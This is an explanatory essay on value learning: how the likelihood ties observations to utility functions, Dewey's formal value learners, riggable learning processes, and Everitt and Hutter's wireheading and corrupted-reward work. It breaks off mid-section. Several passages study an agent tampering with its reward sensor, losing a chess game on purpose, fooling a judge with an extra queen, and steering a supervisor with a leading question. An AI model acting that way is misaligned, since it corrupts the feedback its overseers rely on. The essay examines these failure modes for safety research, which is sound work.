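# Specifying the likelihood in value learning: how observations are tied to utility functions, and what "the true utility function" then means

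## Candidate utilities, evidence and the rule that connects them

Value learning is a family of proposals in artificial intelligence for agents that learn what to aim for instead of having the designer specify it. The agent starts out unsure which of many possible aims is right, and adjusts its confidence in them as it observes what people say, what they choose and how they label examples. To do this, it needs a rule that connects the evidence to the aims. The designer writes that rule, and the agent's conclusions depend on it as much as on the evidence.

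A utility function represents an aim by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The reference entry *utility function* uses ice cream as its example. Suppose vanilla scores 5, chocolate 8 and no ice cream 0. The agent compares gambles by averaging the utilities of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes. An even chance of chocolate or nothing is worth 4, which is less than the 5 for certain vanilla. A 70% chance of chocolate, with nothing otherwise, is worth 5.6, so the agent takes that gamble over the vanilla.

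The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If chocolate scored 6, the agent would still prefer it to vanilla, but the 70% gamble would score only 4.2, so the agent would take the vanilla over the gamble. Doubling every number would change none of its choices. For an agent that acts over a long period, the "outcome" may be the whole history of what it did and saw. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, designers more often score single steps with a reward function. The agent then maximises the total reward, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

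### Why not write the function by hand?

A designer who writes an agent's utility function by hand may leave out things they care about, which is dangerous if the agent is very capable. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of an agent told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on, even though the designer cares about avoiding both.

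One might hope that an agent would simply ignore whatever the function leaves out. Soares, drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues that it will often do something worse. An optimiser will push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values whenever that buys a little more of the variables that are in it. Soares's example is an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to have a machine bring about as many signs of human happiness as possible, as judged by a trained recogniser of faces and voices. The highest score comes from mass-producing cheap dolls that trigger the recogniser. Requiring real humans closes off the dolls, but the agent still wants the highest count, and the next cheapest route may be drugs or direct stimulation of the brain. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

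The difficulty arises even in systems far short of superintelligence. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many steps as possible well fed, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward function had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended.

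The experts had mostly judged how good each situation was on its own, but the learning algorithm adds up rewards over time. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty scores at least as well as being fed, the best plan is to walk to the water and keep drinking.

Checking a function once it exists is also hard, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) points out. In one example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers look reasonable, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 on average, so the function ranks it above a car that stays parked, even though few people would allow the first car on the road.

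Language models can now do some of this work by writing reward code, observing how the trained agent behaves and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared such systems on simulated control tasks and found that combining a handful of simple design choices beat the earlier methods tested. Automating this work saves labour, but someone or something still has to supply feedback about which behaviour is better.

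### Learning it instead

Soares observes that nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, yet programmers can build a system that learns to recognise cats from examples. By analogy, a system might be able to learn values that nobody can formally specify. Rohin Shah argues more generally in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) that small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, but machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a huge space when it has enough data, so one could use data about human behaviour to find the utility function.

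Soares stresses that a machine could understand its makers' intentions perfectly well and have no inclination to act on them, much as people who learn what natural selection "intended" by sex do not give up contraception. A value learner therefore has to use what it learns about people's wants as its own objective. It does this by maximising expected utility, with each candidate utility function weighted by its current probability. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this type in 2011, according to LessWrong's *Value Learning*.

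Inverse reinforcement learning is a less exotic example of the same structure. A program watches someone perform a task and infers the reward function behind the behaviour. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the Bayesian version as one way to apply three principles from Russell: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. They ran their method on gridworlds, a highway simulator and two Atari games, in some cases from raw pixels.

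Chatbot training uses a related idea. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) outline the usual procedure in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A language model produces two answers, a person picks one, and developers train a reward model on many such picks to predict which answers people will prefer. They then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A standard reward model gives a single best guess instead of a probability distribution, but it also depends on an assumption about how a person's picks relate to what the person wants.

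### Bayes' rule for utilities

Write $u$ for a candidate utility function and $e$ for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability the agent should assign to $u$ after seeing $e$:

$$P(u \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid u)\,P(u)}{\sum_{u'} P(e \mid u')\,P(u')}$$

The denominator adds up the same product for every candidate and serves only to make the final probabilities sum to one. The posterior (the probability of $u$ after the evidence) is therefore proportional to the prior (its probability before the evidence) times the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if $u$ is the true utility function).

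The designer therefore has to supply three things.

The candidates are the utility functions to which the agent gives nonzero probability. Booth and colleagues drew up a list of this kind for a different purpose. They let each of the four numbers in their grid problem take one of nine values, removed the combinations that were obviously wrong, and had 5,196 reward functions left. If the right function is missing from such a list, no amount of evidence can add it, because its probability starts at zero and stays there however much it is multiplied.

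A designer can use the **prior** to put in what they already know about the task, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. That paper mentions uniform, Gaussian and Beta distributions as options and uses the uniform one, which favours no candidate over another.

For each candidate utility function, the designer has to specify a likelihood, which is how probable each possible observation would be if that candidate were true. This amounts to a theory of how people with given wants behave. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe the simplest case, which is to assume that people choose roughly optimally for their utility function and infer the function from their choices by inverting the decision process. The usual formula is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people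 pick better options more often but not always. Bayes' rule can be used with any such theory. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the framework accepts different models of the person, each giving a different likelihood function.

If the agent treats its observations as independent, it applies the prior once and the likelihood at every observation. The effect of a somewhat skewed prior therefore tends to fade as evidence accumulates, provided the evidence distinguishes between the candidate utility functions, but the effect of a skewed likelihood compounds.

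### A guest asks for tea

A household robot is serving a guest and considers two candidate utility functions for them. A tea-lover's function assigns 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, while a coffee-lover's assigns 0 to tea and 1 to coffee. The robot gives each a probability of 0.5 before anyone speaks. There is a pot of tea on the table, and the guest says "tea, please."

Suppose the designer assumes that guests are frank, so that a tea-lover says these words with probability 0.9 and a coffee-lover with probability 0.1. The two products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing the first by their sum gives a probability of 0.9 that the guest is a tea-lover, so the robot pours tea.

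Now suppose the designer assumed that guests are polite. A coffee-lover does not want to put anyone to the trouble of making a fresh pot, and so with probability 0.6 asks for the tea that is already brewed. A tea-lover worries that accepting at the first offer would look greedy, so mostly says "nothing for me, thanks" and asks for tea with probability only 0.3. The products are 0.15 for the tea-lover and 0.30 for the coffee-lover, so the probability that the guest is a tea-lover is 0.15 / 0.45, or one third. Coffee now has expected utility 2/3 and tea 1/3, so the robot makes coffee for a guest who asked for tea.

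| Assumption about guests | "Tea, please" from a tea-lover | "Tea, please" from a coffee-lover | Posterior for tea-lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Polite | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The 0.3 and 0.6 do not have to sum to one, because that requirement applies to the probabilities of the different things a single kind of guest might say. The conclusion depends only on the ratio between the two columns, which is 9 to 1 for frank guests and 1 to 2 for polite ones. If manners led both kinds of guest to name the brewed drink equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the robot would learn nothing from the request.

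More evidence of the same kind would move the two robots' conclusions further apart, even though both see the same behaviour. Suppose the guest says "tea, please" on five visits, and each robot treats the visits as independent. With the frank rule, the odds in favour of a tea-lover rise to 59,049 to 1. With the polite rule, they fall to 1 to 32, a probability of about 3%.

The robot could also be unsure about the speaker's manners. If it gives the two assumptions equal weight, the chance of hearing the request is 0.6 from a tea-lover and 0.35 from a coffee-lover, and the posterior after one request is about 0.63. This answer is more cautious and probably more sensible. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) tests a similar remedy in simulation. A listener infers rewards from what a speaker says, and has to assume how far ahead the speaker is thinking. If the listener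 assumes a longer horizon than the speaker has in mind, it over-generalises and does worse than a listener who takes the words literally. Spreading probability over several horizons makes the inferences more conservative and avoids that risk. But averaging likelihoods gives another likelihood, and someone still has to choose the horizons in the simulation, or "frank", "polite" and their weights in the robot's case.

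The numbers in the tea example are invented, but similar manners exist. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) studies taarof, the Iranian system of ritual politeness. In one of its scenarios, a boss offers an employee a cup of coffee, and the employee should decline at first and accept later. In another, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, whose refusal could seem disrespectful. So "no, thank you" is weak evidence about thirst in the first scenario and much stronger evidence in the second. In situations that call for taarof, native Persian speakers gave responses that met the expected norm 81.8% of the time, compared with 42.3% for non-Iranians. The study measured what people would say, not what they would infer about someone's wants, but a listener who doesn't know the custom would struggle to specify the likelihood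 correctly.

Even speakers of one language can differ. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, asked 49 British and American participants how strongly they took remarks such as "You've been very helpful". The British participants read "quite" as a weaker word than the Americans did, and "very" as a stronger one. To explain the gap, the researchers modelled a speaker who trades off being informative, being kind and being brief, and a listener who works backwards:

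$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{words}) \propto P(\text{words} \mid \text{state})\,P(\text{state})$$

This is Bayes' rule for utilities with a different unknown. The differences between the two groups came partly from the literal meanings of the words and partly from how much effort it takes speakers to add a modifier. Both are part of the likelihood, so a designer who got either wrong would misread one of the groups and couldn't detect the mistake from the remarks alone.

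### Two open questions

Value learning was supposed to spare the designer from writing down what people want, but the designer still has to specify the likelihood, the rule that connects what people want to what they do. This may be an easier problem, or it may be the original one restated. A commenter on Shah's post suspects the latter, because one has to specify what counts as "the human", how to treat a person who is inconsistent, and how to read the data, and each specification can be wrong in ways that a strong optimiser will exploit. Shah's setting already allows unlimited computing power and data, so neither can be counted on to correct a bad rule.

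The other question is what "true utility function" refers to once the likelihood is fixed. Bayes' rule, as applied here, uses the probability of the evidence if $u$ is the *true* utility function. After a thousand requests for tea, the polite robot is almost certain that it is serving a coffee-lover. If the true utility function is whatever the robot would believe after all the evidence it could get, then the robot is right by definition, and the guest is a coffee-lover because the designer wrote 0.3 and 0.6. If the robot can be wrong, then something other than its rule determines what the guest wants, and the designer should be able to say what that is.

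## What the designer writes in formal value learners

The tea-serving robot had two candidate utility functions and one sentence to interpret. Researchers have also defined value learners that may face any environment and weigh any number of candidates. The most general of these would need unlimited computing power, so nobody could run them. But each definition is only a few lines long, so it is easy to see which parts the designer has to fill in.

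### Dewey's three agents

These definitions are modelled on AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates the weights as observations come in and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts out uncertain about the reward function as well as about the rest of its environment. But it learns about the reward function only by learning to predict the numbers on its reward channel, and its goal is to maximise their total.

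In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that this is a bad design for very capable machines, because in the real world such an agent can only have the goal of maximising expected reward. That isn't a human goal, so the agent will often act in ways that conflict with what people want. Dewey's alternatives keep AIXI's way of planning and change only what the agent maximises.

Suppose the agent acts for $m$ steps. Let $h$ be a complete interaction history, meaning every action and observation from the first step to the last, and let $h_{<k}$ be the part before step $k$. The agent has a distribution $P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$, which is its probability that the complete history will turn out to be $h$, given what has happened so far and given that it now takes action $a$. In slightly simplified notation, the reward maximiser chooses

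$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,(r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

where "arg max" picks out the action that makes the expression after it largest, and $r_k, \dots, r_m$ are the rewards still to come.

The **observation-utility maximiser** replaces the rewards with a utility function that the designer has written:

$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,U(h)$$

The **value learner** replaces the single function with an average over candidates:

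$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_U U(h)\,P_2(U \mid h)$$

Here $P_2(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything in the history $h$.

$P_1$ concerns what will happen, and AIXI's general-purpose prior can supply it. The list of candidates and $P_2$ have no comparable default. Dewey says designers can build value learners that learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, if they give the agent an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. He acknowledges that this part is not trivial to design.

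A designer could produce $P_2$ by writing a prior and a likelihood and applying Bayes' rule, as the tea robot's designer did. The formula also works with any other rule that turns a history into probabilities over candidates. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a process for learning a reward function as a conditional distribution $P(R \mid h)$ over reward functions $R$, given complete histories $h$. The forum post *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* gives the reason for this definition. Whether the agent learns by cooperating with a person, asking questions or watching, it ends up with a probability for each candidate, and the map from histories to those probabilities captures all that matters about the method.

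### A value learner is a utility maximiser

The inner sum in the value learner's formula depends on $h$ and on nothing else that varies. The designer fixes the candidates and $P_2$ before the agent starts. What we call learning is the agent evaluating the same fixed $P_2$ on longer and longer histories. So we can give the inner sum a name:

$$\bar U(h) = \sum_U U(h)\,P_2(U \mid h)$$

Substituting it into the formula gives

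$$a_k = \arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,\bar U(h)$$

which is the observation-utility maximiser with $\bar U$ in place of $U$. The two agents take the same action in every situation. (With infinitely many candidates the sum has to converge, which it does if the utilities are bounded.) The converse is immediate, because an observation-utility maximiser is a value learner whose $P_2$ always gives probability one to the same function. Anyone who writes down a list of candidates and a $P_2$ has therefore written a utility function over histories, whether or not they think of it that way.

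The tea robot example illustrates this function. Suppose a history consists of what the guest says, either "tea, please" or something else, and which drink the robot serves. The two candidates and their even prior are the same as before, and so are the chances that each guest asks for tea. Under the frank rule, a tea-lover asks for tea with probability 0.9 and a coffee-lover with probability 0.1. Under the polite rule, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6.

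| History | $\bar U$, frank rule | $\bar U$, polite rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Tea, please"; robot serves tea | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| "Tea, please"; robot serves coffee | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Something else; robot serves tea | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Something else; robot serves coffee | 0.90 | 0.36 |

A programmer who had never heard of value learning could type in either column as an ordinary utility function, and the robot would behave exactly the same. A designer who changes 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.6 is rewriting the column. The guest's actual tastes affect the robot only through what the guest says.

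This reduction was published some time ago. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* points out how similar the last two of Dewey's formulas are and concludes that updating utility functions on the history "just gives you back a utility function". Armstrong and colleagues define the same weighted sum for reward functions and note that the value of a learning process is the expected value of the single function this sum produces.

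A short $P_2$ can replace a very long table for $\bar U$, which is the appeal of value learning. If the guest comes five times, there are 1,024 possible histories, and a full table would need an entry for each, but the rule that generates the table still consists of one prior and two likelihoods. The derivation therefore does not show that $\bar U$ is as hard to write as the utility function the designer originally wanted. Whether a short and correct $P_2$ exists when the candidates are human values is a separate question.

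### Which history the agent uses

The value learner's formula weights each candidate utility function by $P_2(U \mid h)$, where $h$ is the complete history, including the part that hasn't happened yet. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why weighting by the agent's present beliefs, $P_2(U \mid h_{<k})$, fails, using the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work.

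Suppose the drone gives each address probability 0.5, a sandwich at the right address is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is reduces utility by 0.1. By the drone's present weights, a sandwich at either address is worth 0.5. If it finds out first, it still delivers to one address, so by those weights the result is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The drone therefore delivers without finding out. If it instead uses the weights it will have at the end, finding out first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it finds out and delivers to the right address.

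An agent that uses its present beliefs also works against its own earlier plans. *Reward function learning*, another forum post, describes a household robot that is unsure whether its job is cooking or washing. Cooking two pizzas is worth 1 under the cooking function, cleaning up some mud is worth 0.5 under the washing function, and each step subtracts 0.05. In one version, entering the pizza room also sets the robot's job to cooking. The best plan under its initial fifty-fifty weights is to cook and then wash, which has an expected value of 0.6. But once the robot has cooked, it is certain that its job is cooking, so it switches itself off and leaves the mud, which has an expected value of only 0.45 under the initial weights.

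Using the complete history fixes both problems, but it gives the agent an incentive to influence which evidence it receives. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker function yields 10 and the doctor function yields 1, because becoming a banker is easier. Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Then $\bar U$ is 10 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, so the child asks the mother.

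If 1 is subtracted from both reward functions whenever the child asks the mother, asking the father becomes better according to both the banker function and the doctor function. The child still asks the mother, because that yields 9 and asking the father yields 1. The child is maximising $\bar U$ correctly. The fault is in $P_2$, which makes the right career depend on whom the child chooses to ask.

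Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choices can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. They call it *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle which reward function is correct, so that the agent can only find those facts out:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over possible environments. If the child is sure that the parents agree, the same rule of believing whichever parent the child asks becomes uninfluenceable, because asking either parent only reveals which environment the child is in.

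This removes the incentive to rig the answer, but it also makes explicit that the designer must write $P(R \mid \mu)$, which specifies which reward function is correct in each possible world. The designer can make any process uninfluenceable by picking a default course of action and telling the agent to use whatever result $P_2$ would have given if the agent had followed that course. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in a small gridworld with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The default was to walk straight to the mother, which made her answer the correct one by construction.

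In one run, the ordinary agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". Its beliefs would stay at fifty-fifty as long as it asked neither of them, so it avoided them and pursued the money. It valued this plan at 4.9, but by the mother's standard it earned −0.1. The agent with the default knew what she would have said, fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. These experiments show that the construction protects the agent's evidence, but they cannot show that the designer was right to choose the mother as the person to ask. The paper also acknowledges that the words "asking" and "parent" need definitions.

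A riggable process and a sound one can have the same $\bar U$, because different sets of candidates can average out to the same function. A robot that is permanently unsure whether its guest loves tea or coffee behaves just like a robot that is certain its guest values both drinks at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues give a stranger example, in which the child thinks all four combinations of parental answers are equally likely. Its process is influenceable, but they construct an uninfluenceable one in which, when both parents would say "banker", the correct reward function is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The child acts the same way under both processes, so its behaviour can't show which function is "true".

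### AIXI with a utility function of the designer's choice

If a value learner reduces to a utility function over histories, it matters which of these functions an agent can maximise. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a general utility function $u$ on interaction histories and prove that an optimal policy exists if $u$ is continuous. Roughly, $u$ is continuous if a long enough initial stretch of any history determines its utility to any desired precision.

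Without the continuity condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent may press a button once, earning $1 - 1/t$ if it does so at step $t$. It should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step always earns more, so no best policy exists. The condition also applies to $\bar U$. Suppose the robot's $P_2$ depended only on how often a guest asks for tea in the very long run, so that no finite number of requests affected it. Then $\bar U$ would not be continuous, and the theorem would not guarantee that a best way to serve drinks exists.

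The designer also has to decide how to interpret hypotheses that stop predicting, a choice that seems at first to have little to do with values. Some hypotheses in AIXI's mixture predict the history up to a point and then assign no probability to anything further. If the designer treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, they have to assign utilities to histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the designer can equally well treat it as ignorance about what comes next. They examine a cautious rule, the Choquet integral, which assumes the worst possible continuation.

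The choice can change what the agent does. In one example, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1 per step, while action 2 gives 2 per step but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction each time. Step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If ending the interaction means no further reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Under the "pessimistic" rule, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the pessimistic rule leads the agent to choose the riskier action.

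Wyeth and Hutter observe that a utility function that users can specify may be desirable for AI alignment. Their results cover how an agent with such a utility function plans, but they take the function $u$ as given, including its values for histories that end early.

### Learning utilities from a reward signal

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a value learner with an explicit likelihood. They aim to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of earning the reward. For example, an intelligent chess program that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing might modify its sensors to always report 1. They want an agent that people can still steer with rewards, but that treats the rewards as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal.

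The agent takes an action $a$, which puts the world into a state $s$. A *principal*, the person or device that evaluates the state, observes $s$ and emits an *inner reward* $\check r = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent instead sees $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ is the *delusion function* of the state. This function leaves the inner reward unchanged if the sensors are intact, and turns every inner reward into 1 if the agent has fixed its sensor at 1. The setup has only one action and one reward to keep the mathematics simple.

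The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(s \mid a)$ and $B(r \mid s)$ are its predictions about what state an action will lead to and what reward it will observe there. $C(u)$ is its prior over candidate utility functions, and the likelihood is

$$C(r \mid s, u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(s) = r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In other words, a candidate predicts that the reward will be exactly the utility it assigns to the state. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior $C(u \mid s, r)$. As with Dewey's value learner, write $\bar U$ for the candidates' average verdict, weighted by the posterior:

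$$\bar U(s, r) = \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r)$$

The value of an action is the average the agent expects to end up with:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,\bar U(s, r)$$

This looks like an agent that cares about the world and uses rewards only to find out what is good. It is in fact a reward maximiser, and the proof is short. Once the agent has observed reward $r$ in state $s$, every candidate with $u(s) \neq r$ has probability zero. All the candidates that remain assign the value $r$ to $s$, so their average is also $r$, however the prior divides the weight between them. Therefore $\bar U(s, r) = r$, and

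$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,r$$

which is the expected reward. (The argument assumes that at least one candidate fits each reward the agent might see.)

This is the earlier reduction again, with $\bar U$ equal to the observed reward. The candidates and the prior drop out, so the likelihood alone determines what the agent maximises.

Everitt and Hutter give a small chess example of the consequences. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and it has two candidate utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The true one, $u_1$, has prior probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to losing. The other, $u_2$, has prior probability 1/3 and assigns +1 to losing. The agent's best action is to lose on purpose while fixing its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible under $u_1$, so the agent becomes certain of $u_2$ and values the result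 at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

### The consistency constraint

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict which actions the agent may take. The prior and the likelihood together imply a probability for each reward, $C(r \mid s) = \sum_u C(u)\,C(r \mid s, u)$, which is the total prior weight of the candidates that value $s$ at $r$. An action is *consistency preserving* if, in every state it might lead to,

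$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

The probability the agent assigns to seeing each reward must equal the probability, under its prior over utility functions, that the outcome is worth that much. Losing with a rigged sensor violates this requirement, because the agent predicts a reward of 1 with certainty ($B = 1$) but puts only a third of its prior weight on utility functions that value losing at 1 ($C = 1/3$).

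Under this constraint, the value of an action becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The proof replaces $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$ in the original formula. This cancels the denominator of the posterior $C(u \mid s, r)$, which is also $C(r \mid s)$, and summing over all rewards leaves the prior $C(u)$. The agent therefore expects its beliefs about the goal to stay the same on average. Everitt and Hutter relate this to conservation of expected ethics, a principle from *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which studied when agents have a motive to manipulate the process that selects their values. An agent can still learn from the reward it receives, much as looking inside a fridge tells you whether there is milk, although deciding to open it does not.

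In the chess example, losing honestly is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than 0, so the agent avoids losing.

The theorem needs the two sets of beliefs to be available and the constraint to leave the agent something to do. Everitt and Hutter make three assumptions:

- $B$ and $C$ agree about rewards in every state where the sensors work.
- At least one consistency-preserving action exists.
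- Sensors do not become deluded unless the agent deliberately makes them so, which is what entitles the agent to treat the reward it sees as the reward the principal gave.

Making $B$ and $C$ agree takes the most work. One approach is to start with the agent's predictions in a few states where the designer is sure the sensors are intact, then solve a set of linear equations for the prior that would match them. The alternative is to start with the prior and specify how each state distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter fear that this is too hard in most settings. A designer who could do it would hardly need the constraint, because the agent could then maximise the inner reward directly.

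The constraint also allows some tampering. A sensor stuck at 0 satisfies it in the neutral position, since both candidates predict 0 there. The argument is that the agent gains nothing by sticking the sensor, so it has no reason to do so. Some utility functions also reward delusion outright. A candidate that assigns each state the value the sensor reports will fit every reward the agent sees, so the designer has to exclude such candidates or give them very little weight.

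Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor: working, sign-reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. There were ten candidate utility functions, and the agents could go to any state. The plain reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered its prior accurately from two states that the designers knew to be undeluded, and under most settings the constraint allowed it to choose only states with working sensors. This confirms that the mathematics works as intended when someone can identify undeluded states, which was easy here because the designers had built the states themselves.

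The paper compares what each kind of agent requires:

| Agent | Easy to control | Avoids wireheading | What the designer specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Utility maximiser | No | Yes | A utility for every state |
| Value learner | Depends | Depends | $P(u \mid \text{observation})$ |
| Consistency-preserving learner | Yes | Yes | The prior $C(u)$ |

The last row understates what the designer must specify for the new agent. It omits the likelihood, because the paper has already fixed it by setting the reward equal to the utility of the state. It also omits the list of candidates, which Everitt and Hutter treat as an open problem, along with finding a robust way to specify a prior consistent with $B$. The theorem covers only one action, so the agent chooses by its prior alone and has no later decision in which to use what it learns. The paper leaves the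 extension to many steps for future work.

### The chess judge

Everitt and Hutter suggest thinking of the principal as a chess judge who emits 1 when the agent has won, −1 when it has lost and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge mistakes a stalemate, which is a draw, for a checkmate and emits 1. This signal is the inner reward, which is by definition the true utility of the state, so $u^*$ is 1 for this stalemate and the agent is right to count it as a win. The delusion function doesn't apply to the judge's honest mistake, because it covers only changes to the signal after it leaves the judge, and by assumption these occur only when the agent causes them.

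Suppose the agent gives prior probability 0.99 to "the ordinary rules of chess" and 0.01 to "the ordinary rules, except that this stalemate counts as a win". The ordinary rules assign the stalemate 0, so a reward of 1 has likelihood zero under them. If the stalemate is mistakenly ruled a win once, the agent becomes certain of the second candidate, and no later evidence can raise the probability of the ordinary rules above zero.

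A designer who wanted to allow for mistakes could say that the judge emits the wrong number 2% of the time in such positions. The products would be 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 for the ordinary rules and 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 for the odd ones, so the agent would still give the ordinary rules a probability of about 0.67. But $u^*$ would no longer be whatever the judge emits. To specify the 2% error rate, the designer needs some other standard for what the judge *should* have emitted.

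The same gap allows deception. If the agent slips an extra queen onto the board and the judge doesn't notice, the signal from judge to agent is still intact, so the state counts as undeluded in the model and the action passes the consistency test. The constraint protects the transmission of the judge's verdict, but the verdict itself is stipulated to be correct.

A year later, Everitt, Hutter and three co-authors instead counted an evaluator's bugs and misjudgements as corruption of the reward, along with cases where someone deceives the supervisor (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*). In one example, a program trained on a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets and lost every race. Its score was high, but its true reward was low because the designers had wanted it to race. By this standard, the judge's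 stalemate ruling is an error, although the agent observes the same reward in both papers.

If the true reward can differ from the observed one, the agent needs to know how the two can differ. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in the worst case. Any true reward function with values between 0 and 1 can be flipped so that the best states become the worst, and some pattern of corruption will make the flipped function produce exactly the same observations. Whatever reward the agent gains under one function, it misses under the other, so every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst agent possible. To prove that an agent can do better, the designer has to assume something about the corruption, such as a set of states where it never occurs and a limit on how many others it affects.

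Everitt and Hutter (2018) move the true utility function further from the signal in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they later replaced. The function now represents the human designer's preferences over what happens in the world. Since the agent sees only histories, they translate it into a function of histories by taking the expected true utility of the world given each history. They define an agent's misalignment as the expected gap between this translated function and the one the agent maximises, after putting both on a common scale. $\bar U$ can now be wrong, because it can fail to match the designer's preferences. But calculating the gap requires already having the designer's utility function.

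In one of their examples, a learner could go wrong by this measure even with a sensor that works perfectly. A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question, worded so that the answer will almost certainly be "paper clips", and takes the answer as evidence of what the supervisor wants. Everitt and Hutter note in their 2018 report that a more intelligent system would have recognised that the answer was predictable whatever the supervisor preferred. By Bayes' rule, the answer should hardly change the robot's beliefs, because the likelihood of "paper clips" is nearly the same under both candidate utility functions.

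When a judge emits numbers, the designer can use the obvious likelihood, in which the number is the utility. Everitt and Hutter point out that their framework also covers learning from people's actions. In that case, $r$ is the principal's action, and $C(r \mid s, u)$ is the probability that someone with utility function $u$ would take that action in state $s$. An action isn't a utility, so the rule $u(s) = r$ no longer makes sense, and the designer has to specify how someone with a given utility function behaves.

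## Likelihoods for choices, statements and labels

Researchers use only a few rules for how people with a given utility function behave, and most of them are versions of one formula. But the rules are based on different assumptions about what the person is doing, so utilities inferred under different rules mean different things.

### Demonstrations

Suppose someone guides a robot arm along a path to teach it how to carry a mug of coffee. The strictest rule assumes that no other path would have been better. If $\xi_D$ is the path the person showed, and $r(\xi)$ is the total reward of a path under some candidate reward function, then

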